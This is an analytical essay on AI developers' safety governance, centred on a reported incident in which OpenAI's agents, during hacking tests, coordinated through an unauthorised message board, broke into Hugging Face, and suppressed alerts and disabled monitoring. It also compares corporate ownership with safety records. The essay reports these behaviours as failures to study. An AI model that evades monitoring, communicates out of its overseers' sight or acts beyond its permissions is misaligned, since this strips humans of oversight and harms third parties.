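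Most of the evidence is about OpenAI, partly because it had the most public incident and published a long account of it. Its rivals may have had similar problems that nobody has described.

### Computing power and people

Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, and they compete for it with colleagues who build products. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years.

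OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their departures within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI moved some of the other members elsewhere in the company, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian article relaying CNBC's reporting. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety.

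Leike ran the team, so he knew what it received, but he had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. His complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because a company that promises a share over four years can provide little in the first year and more later. By closing the team, OpenAI removed the easiest way to check whether it would have provided more.

OpenAI also lost safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said about 16 remained by August. These figures are one former employee's count and depend on whose work he included. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, and he did not describe a budget cut like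 TD Bank's. If he is right, the staff shortage partly resulted from lost influence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later gave a different explanation. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The New Yorker also drew on memos that Sutskever compiled and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI. The magazine argues that OpenAI systematically abandoned its original commitment to safety as it grew, according to Tech Brew's summary. Notes written at the time are less affected by hindsight than later interviews, but Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

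Brundage was less critical when he left. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he was excited to see the company increase its investment in safety culture and processes. He had worked there for more than six years and advised it on preparing for AGI. His account and Leike's can both be true, because a company can spend more on safety overall while one research team lacks the resources it needs.

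Safety resources seem to have grown more recently. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment and was using significantly more computing power for monitoring. Wells Fargo also expanded its central risk department after its problems became public.

### Was the preparedness team disbanded?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin points out that the two sides describe similar arrangements. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its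 head of safety, Saachi Jain.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether these people still form a team, but their authority depends more on whom they report to. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its specialists report to a safety executive, which is closer to the arrangement Wells Fargo adopted after the scandal than to the one it had before.

Dividing the work by subject risks missing dangerous combinations. If a model scores just below the limit in both cybersecurity and self-improvement, each specialist could reasonably pass it, even though a model with both abilities may be more dangerous than either score indicates. Someone has to look at the results together, and under OpenAI's arrangement that would presumably be Jain or the Safety Advisory Group.

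The reorganisation came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the company reportedly described it as streamlining before a share listing. This suggests a commercial motive but does not establish one, since companies also reorganise to fix problems. The preparedness team also had no veto to lose, because the chief executive or a delegate has the final say.

xAI has also reportedly dissolved its safety team. Elon Musk, who controls the company, replied that safety is everyone's job, which defends the arrangement more than it denies the report. Musk's reply fits the first line of the three lines model but leaves out the second. An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe can object without a second line, but she must do so as a colleague of the people who want to launch, and she may share their deadline.

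### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence on whether safety teams lost information comes from the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability in July 2026. The agents had been using a shared software system as a message board for one another, without OpenAI's authorisation. Some employees saw signs of this well before the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the earliest and latest of these signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert in June, taken from OpenAI's longer technical report. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes what OpenAI did on 17 July.

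| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
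| 5 July | Heavy use by agents had caused an outage the day before | Security staff repaired and rebuilt the system, and testing resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert pointed to unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and found that its own agents were responsible |

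The main attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI learned of its role about a week later.

OpenAI admits that the existence of the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" responsible for the response in July. This is structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense. The leaders who had to make the decision lacked information that another group had, and OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld it. By his own account, Michael Teal was in a similar position at Boeing.

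The July response also resembles the case-by-case approach of Wells Fargo's personnel staff and lawyers. OpenAI's security staff treated the outage as a fault in one system and fixed that fault, but the company did not yet understand what the agents' messages implied about its ability to contain them.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault.

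The on-call staff may look worse in hindsight than they were, especially if they handled many similar alerts that month that proved harmless. The earlier observation in May strengthens the case against OpenAI, because the company had two separate signs of the same behaviour before the July outage. But anyone who knew of only one would have had less reason to worry.

### Monitors that were not running

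OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The software monitored many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI did not run it on the tests that led to the attack.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after the attack, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, so the version available in early July might have done worse.

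OpenAI used fewer safeguards in these tests to find out what its models could do. This can justify removing a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack, because otherwise the test would measure the refusal. But it is a poor reason for not monitoring the models, since a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person should not change the result unless that person intervenes.

Cost may explain the gap, since monitoring takes extra computing power, but OpenAI's account doesn't give cost, launch schedules or competition as a reason. The tests were also part of the company's safety work, because it uses the results to choose safeguards for a release. The safety check itself was unsafe, which is different from a product team skipping a check, and commercial pressure may or may not have contributed.

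OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike NASA before the Challenger launch, OpenAI now puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue.

Under the rule, a team that receives 200 severe alerts a month and clears 95% of them in time will have to stop work ten times a month. Most of those pauses may turn out to have been unnecessary. Managers will have the strongest reason to loosen the rule when a pause threatens a launch.

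### Four accounts of what went wrong

OpenAI was investigating itself, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research to study the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They aimed to reach an independent understanding of how the models behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

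OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and let them speak to staff. METR called this an excellent precedent. But according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. The missed warnings came earlier, between late May and 5 July. The investigators could therefore learn a lot about the agents but much less about why the company had not acted sooner.

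METR has since called for broader independent inquiries into such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. This could take weeks or months. Such an inquiry could end after finding a flaw in the training. To examine commercial pressure, investigators would also have to ask who set the schedule, who decided not to run the monitors, and what someone would have lost by stopping a test.

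On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble, broke its internal policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

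The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but does not know first-hand. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the state may lack the internal records needed to prove its claim about culture. In the complaint's opening pages, the state infers the culture from what OpenAI did and does not quote an executive choosing speed over safety.

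According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was.

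In its complaint, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California also claims that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Unlike at the banks or Boeing, the system being monitored at OpenAI could apparently interfere with the monitoring.

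OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem and had dealt constructively with the state.

| Account | Organisational cause it offers | Status |
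|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Gaps in monitoring and weak escalation of warnings | Admitted |
| METR and Redwood Research, August | None as its main subject, which was the agents' behaviour | Outside investigation with a scope set by OpenAI |
| California, November | A culture that puts growth and speed before safety | Alleged |
| OpenAI, November | A technical challenge common to the industry | Company's reply to the allegations |

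Other developers' experience gives OpenAI's reply some support. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic responded with the pauses it disclosed in August. Anthropic has admitted mistakes in how it ran its tests, but its disclosures do not show that its safety staff lacked authority or that commercial pressure caused the mistakes.

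An industry-wide problem could still have a commercial cause, since these companies compete, or a technical one, since their models became better at hacking at about the same time. Comparison with a developer that had equally capable models but little commercial pressure would help distinguish these causes, but none exists.

Information has also been slow to reach outsiders. Australian officials said that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal without permission. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Either OpenAI's monitoring had missed the intrusion for some time or the company had delayed disclosing it.

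### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also taken part. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

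A week later they wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to admit embedded assessors, and to preserve its ability to follow models' reasoning.

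The accounts of why they lost their jobs conflict:

- **Korbak** says his managers told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.
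- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.
- **OpenAI** says an investigation found that all three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there was a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

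The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes posts by Korbak and Balesni describing what they were told, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes OpenAI's full statement. OpenAI gave no further details and said it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal and can protect the people involved, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the dismissals.

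OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say the company was still developing its rules for the METR inquiry while it was under way. Dated copies of the rules would be a fairly easy way to check which account is closer to the truth, but they would not show whether OpenAI enforced the same rules against people who had not raised safety concerns.

The effect on other employees depends less on OpenAI's real motive than on what they believe it was. An employee who sees three colleagues leave without a detailed explanation has to guess which conversations are safe, and may avoid even a permitted call to an outside evaluator. OpenAI says it encourages critical debate every day, but Boeing's internal survey suggested that employees can know how to report a problem and still fear the consequences.

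Nobody has published a comparable survey of OpenAI's staff, but some of the evidence points to an open culture, at least until October. The letter notes that 394 employees had signed a petition to slow the pace of frontier development. It also says that the people who wrote it could disagree openly and consult outside experts until the previous week. Their complaint is about a sudden change, which fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI had been silencing its safety staff for years.

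Earlier disputes make the history less clear. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, in 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had previously worked on it, for allegedly leaking information. Later that year, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details of the danger. This could be because the agreements were effective or because the complaint was weak.

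Florida goes further than any of these employees, alleging in a lawsuit over ChatGPT that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Deliberate suppression would be more serious than the failure to pass on warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but this too is an allegation.

Published safety rules are not enough to tell whether staff feel able to object. Stelling and colleagues included risk culture when they rated 12 developers' safety frameworks, but they rated only what the documents said. A company can therefore earn a good rating for promising to protect people who speak up, even if its employees do not believe the promise.

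### David Robinson's criticism of speed

David Robinson left OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany new models. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by People Matters, he argued that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

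Robinson blames culture more than any specific rule. Under its strategy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge. He thinks this has become too dangerous as models grow more powerful. He wants developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster.

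The Hugging Face incident supports his point about layers. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment in which it ran the agents, but it did not run the monitors that could have provided a second layer of protection. The incident is less clear evidence against iterative deployment, because an unreleased internal model was mainly responsible for the attack, and a company that released nothing could have had the same accident.

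There is also a serious argument for releasing models early. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI safety with road safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Cars became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people were already driving. The comparison works best for harms small enough to learn from. Robinson is concerned about an irreversible loss of control, which might leave no chance to improve the safeguards.

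OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had paused some training that summer. But Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It may have resumed because it had met its new safety conditions or because its rivals were still working, and the date alone does not show which.

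Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI prepared for launches, so his account is more valuable than an outsider's impression. It is still one person's judgment, and former employees who write public essays are not a representative sample of those who leave. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also said he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the company's pace made this next to impossible. If others feel the same, a company can lose its internal critics without dismissing any of them.

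### Leaders, safety staff and targets

The best-supported of the three causes is that leaders did not hear about the problem. OpenAI has admitted this and was specific about the dates and the people involved. In its complaint, California separately alleges that the company "ignored or missed" warnings, which leaves open whether anyone with authority knew enough to act.

The evidence that control staff were too weak to object is mixed. Leike's shortage of computing power and the 2024 departures suggest that safety researchers had limited influence, but their research was only partly a control function. The on-call staff in June 2026 apparently could have stopped the test and decided not to. They may have made a mistake without being under pressure. The October dismissals came after the attack, so they cannot help explain it, though they may have made staff more reluctant to object.

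Of the three causes, targets that reward rule-breaking are the least documented at OpenAI. Robinson describes constant launches, and California alleges that growth came first, but neither has produced evidence of anything like Wells Fargo's sales goals or TD Bank's flat budget. To establish this cause, an investigator would need to know what managers' pay and promotion depended on, and whether anyone kept the monitors off or restarted the tests to meet a deadline.

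The agents, however, did have such targets. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models that completed tasks by forbidden methods, which can make the behaviour more common. The hacking test also contained 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

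This figure does not prove that impossible targets caused the attack, because hard tasks would produce more requests for help anyway. The research on dishonesty in people also may not apply to software, which has no job to lose. But OpenAI identifies both the misplaced rewards and the seemingly impossible tasks as contributing causes. It is now changing its training to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

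## Does it matter who owns the company?

Wells Fargo, Credit Suisse, Boeing, Meta and TD Bank's parent company were all publicly traded when their control functions failed. OpenAI is not publicly traded, and Anthropic was not until November 2026. If pressure from shareholders caused the earlier failures, their lessons may not apply to a developer with different owners. Researchers have compared companies with different types of owners by measuring pollution, injuries and deaths, which are easier to measure than the strength of a control function.

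### Pollution by listed and private companies

An investor who owns a tiny part of a listed company may feel little responsibility for what it does, and the company's managers must report profits every quarter. But a private owner may have all their money in one business and attract less public attention. It is therefore unclear in theory which kind of owner is more careful.

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) uses Environmental Protection Agency data to compare American companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. It separates independent private companies from those owned by private-equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years.

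In one study, independent private companies emitted about 33% less than listed ones, after allowing for industry, state, year, size, debt and physical assets. In separate data on the largest emitters, the gap was 72%. Independent companies were also less likely to incur environmental penalties, though this result was weaker when the researchers matched each one with a similar listed company. Companies backed by private equity did not differ reliably from listed ones.

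The adjustments matter a great deal, because on simple averages the listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue. Only 8.4% of the companies with emissions data were independent private companies and 2.3% were owned by private equity, so a real difference in the private-equity group could have gone undetected. Many of the private energy companies were also cooperatives owned by their customers, who may want different things from ordinary investors.

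### Injuries and earnings forecasts

Stock-market analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' earnings, and these forecasts work like sales targets with a sharp threshold. eBay's share price fell 22% after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 missed analysts' forecast by one cent, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether this pressure affects workers by combining earnings data with injury records from individual shops and factories between 2002 and 2011. The sample covered 35,350 annual records from 868 companies, according to their summary, reposted by Metroforensics (2017). OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at those that missed or comfortably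 beat them. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers still found injury rates 5–15% higher at companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts.

Financial trouble alone does not explain the injuries well, because companies that missed their forecasts should then have had at least as many injuries as those that met or narrowly beat them. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries where companies had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees were producing more. The link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

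### Injuries after a change of owner

Comparing the same company before and after it changes owners is better, since much about its workplaces stays the same. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) followed workplaces whose listed parent companies were bought by private-equity firms between 1997 and 2007. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after.

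Injuries per employee fell by 11–15% relative to the comparison group, starting in the second year. Under-reporting probably does not explain the fall, because government inspectors who arrived unannounced were also 22–29% less likely to find a serious violation. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely and collected more information, sometimes including safety data.

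Injuries showed no clear change after buyouts of companies that were already private. This suggests that leaving the stock market mattered, since better management by private-equity firms should have reduced injuries at both private and publicly traded companies. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) linked the improvement at publicly traded companies to relief from short-term market pressure, but in the later version they call any such conclusion speculative.

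Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied American coal mines that came under the ownership of listed companies, either through a sale or because their owner went public. Coal production per working hour rose by 13%. Safety violations linked to unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths increased about fourfold relative to the sample average. Violations linked to the most likely accidents did not show this increase, so managers seem to have mainly taken on risks that were unlikely to cause an accident while they were in charge.

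The effect appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that distant shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers of publicly listed mines cut corners to protect their jobs. However, only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

### Who bears the harm

Together, these studies suggest that private owners care about safety at least as much as shareholders of listed companies do. The findings on private equity are mixed, because injuries fell under its ownership but emissions were no lower than at listed companies.

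One possible explanation is that the two harms fall on different people. An injured worker costs the owner money in fines, compensation and lost time, while greenhouse gases mostly harm people elsewhere. Cohn and colleagues found that companies whose injury rates fell further after a buyout were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a private-equity firm to sell. Owners who want a good price may therefore fix the dangers that would lower it and leave the others.

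AI developers cause both kinds of harm. A developer loses business if its model leaks a customer's files, but a model that helps someone build a weapon mostly harms outsiders, so the pollution study is more relevant to that case.

OpenAI also has little in common with the independent private companies in these studies. In the coal industry, the effect appeared only at mines near the owner's headquarters, which may mean that private owners took more care when they lived near the miners. OpenAI depends on outside investors who expect a return, so it is more like a company backed by private equity. The studies give little reason to think OpenAI is safer than a listed company just because it is private.

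### OpenAI's foundation

Who holds the voting rights in a frontier developer may matter more than whether its shares trade on an exchange, because those rights determine who can overrule its managers. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, proposed in December 2024 to become an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, said it would turn the nonprofit into a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

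The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated different terms, which took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company but holds only about 26% of its value. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

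On paper, this is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh profit against the public purpose. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety decision. Stopping a dangerous model clearly counts, but setting a launch date or the size of a testing team could be treated as an ordinary business decision, as TD Bank's flat budget was.

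Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, whose appointment in September 2026 met a requirement in the memorandum about six weeks before the deadline. When Christiano joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

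Directors who serve on both boards must supervise decisions they helped to make. Some may have other interests too. *Not For Private Gain* notes that two directors who joined in 2026 run companies that are important OpenAI customers. The foundation also gains when OpenAI's value rises. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 10% would have cost the foundation about $13 billion. By December 2026 the foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

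When OpenAI restructured, the critic Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Later testimony weakens this objection. Kolter told a court in 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody at the company had resisted.

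Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long these delays lasted or what prompted them. The committee's members are part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The committee would also have needed information about the agents' message board to act before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has not said whether the committee received any. California's lawsuit over the attack names both the foundation and the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

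### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between an independent trust and its seven founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, can elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They could, however, replace directors who declined to dismiss him.

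The founders control most other votes through Founder LLC, a company they own together. Its single share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote all the investors who bought shares in the listing.

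The balance between the trust and the founders is less clear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are both founders, so if Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain Anthropic's managers only while enough of their colleagues support it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

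Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's must weigh shareholders' financial interests even in decisions about safety. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two directors: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the voting rights of Anthropic's founders with those of founders at older technology companies. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both gave their founders shares with ten votes each. A founder who holds 13% of a company in such shares has 60% of the votes if everyone else has one vote per share.

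Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any board that tried to remove him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Alphabet, but neither is its chief executive, so insiders can still overrule the person who runs it. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

| Developer | Who chooses most directors | Who inside could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes |
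|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's board | The foundation's safety committee, or the company's board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's board |
| Google | Page and Brin | Alphabet's board, with the support of Page and Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody for long |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody for long |

Founder control can protect safety or threaten it, because the founder's judgment matters more than the company's formal controls. A founder with a majority of the votes can postpone a launch without fear of being dismissed after a bad quarter. But he can also close a safety team without persuading anyone, and a risk officer who disagrees with him has no one more powerful in the company to appeal to.

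### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had full control of the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed it. Altman was back in charge within five days of his removal, and three of those four directors left the board.

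OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. But they could not have stopped the staff and the main investor from rebuilding the company elsewhere. Similarly, Credit Suisse's risk staff had the right to demand more margin from Archegos but worried that it would move its business to another bank.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Many probably also trusted him more than they trusted the directors, who gave no details of what he had done wrong. The letter cannot show which reason mattered more.

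The evidence that safety lost to profit in this episode is also mixed. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board lacked some of the information it needed to oversee safety.

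The result suggests that the power to delay a model may be more useful than the greater power to remove the chief executive. Delaying one model hurts investors and employees much less than losing the chief executive, so they have less reason to resist. Kolter's committee apparently delayed two models without a dispute. A long or indefinite halt would be a harder test of the committee's power, because it could threaten the value of the whole company.

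Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty as OpenAI's old board. They could legally replace a majority of the directors, but they would also need enough employees, customers and suppliers to stay with the company.

### Voting rights and the need for capital

The best argument for these structures is that they let leaders choose safety at the expense of profit without losing their jobs. The coal managers Gilje and Wittry studied took more risks when falling prices made their performance look poor to distant shareholders. Anthropic's founders do not depend on such shareholders for their positions. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, so investors cannot easily claim they were misled if it does.

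Investors can influence a company without votes. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion more than it earns each year and has $15 billion in the bank. In 18 months it will need more money, and investors can refuse to provide any unless it changes its plans or structure.

OpenAI's history fits this argument. Its restructuring removed the founders' original cap on investors' profits and put the company on a path to a share listing. The need for capital did not determine the whole outcome, though, because the attorneys general preserved the foundation's control.

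Anthropic's trust is newer and has not faced a public conflict with the company's managers. It already existed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but its independent power over the board did not preserve the pledge. The trustees may have agreed with the change.

Anthropic may be able to resist investors more easily now than before its listing, because selling shares added to its already large cash reserves. But it still needs rapid growth to meet its spending commitments. Each founder also had about 243 million ordinary shares on 30 September, worth about $27 billion at the price when trading opened. Their extra votes shield them from other shareholders, but they still have a strong personal incentive to protect the value of those shares.

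### What a share listing adds

A listed company must publish quarterly results, which exposes it to the pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot remove its founders, but a falling share price would still make it harder to raise money and to attract staff who expect part of their pay in shares. The company could then find it harder to postpone a launch that would bring in revenue just before a quarter ends.

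Listed companies also face more outside scrutiny. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety in calls with investors. Cohn and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that many analysts had covered. Analysts may both create pressure for profits and discourage visible failures, and which effect is stronger may differ between companies.

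Disclosure seems more promising when companies have to publish specific safety figures. Gilje and Wittry cite research by Christensen and colleagues on a law that made listed mine owners include their safety records in financial reports. Safety improved afterwards, but output per worker fell. The mines apparently gave up some production for safety once investors could easily see their records.

Publicly traded AI developers must disclose significant risks and lawsuits, but no comparable rule requires them to publish a standard measure of safety. They could report, for example, how often their agents escaped a test environment and how many tests they ran.

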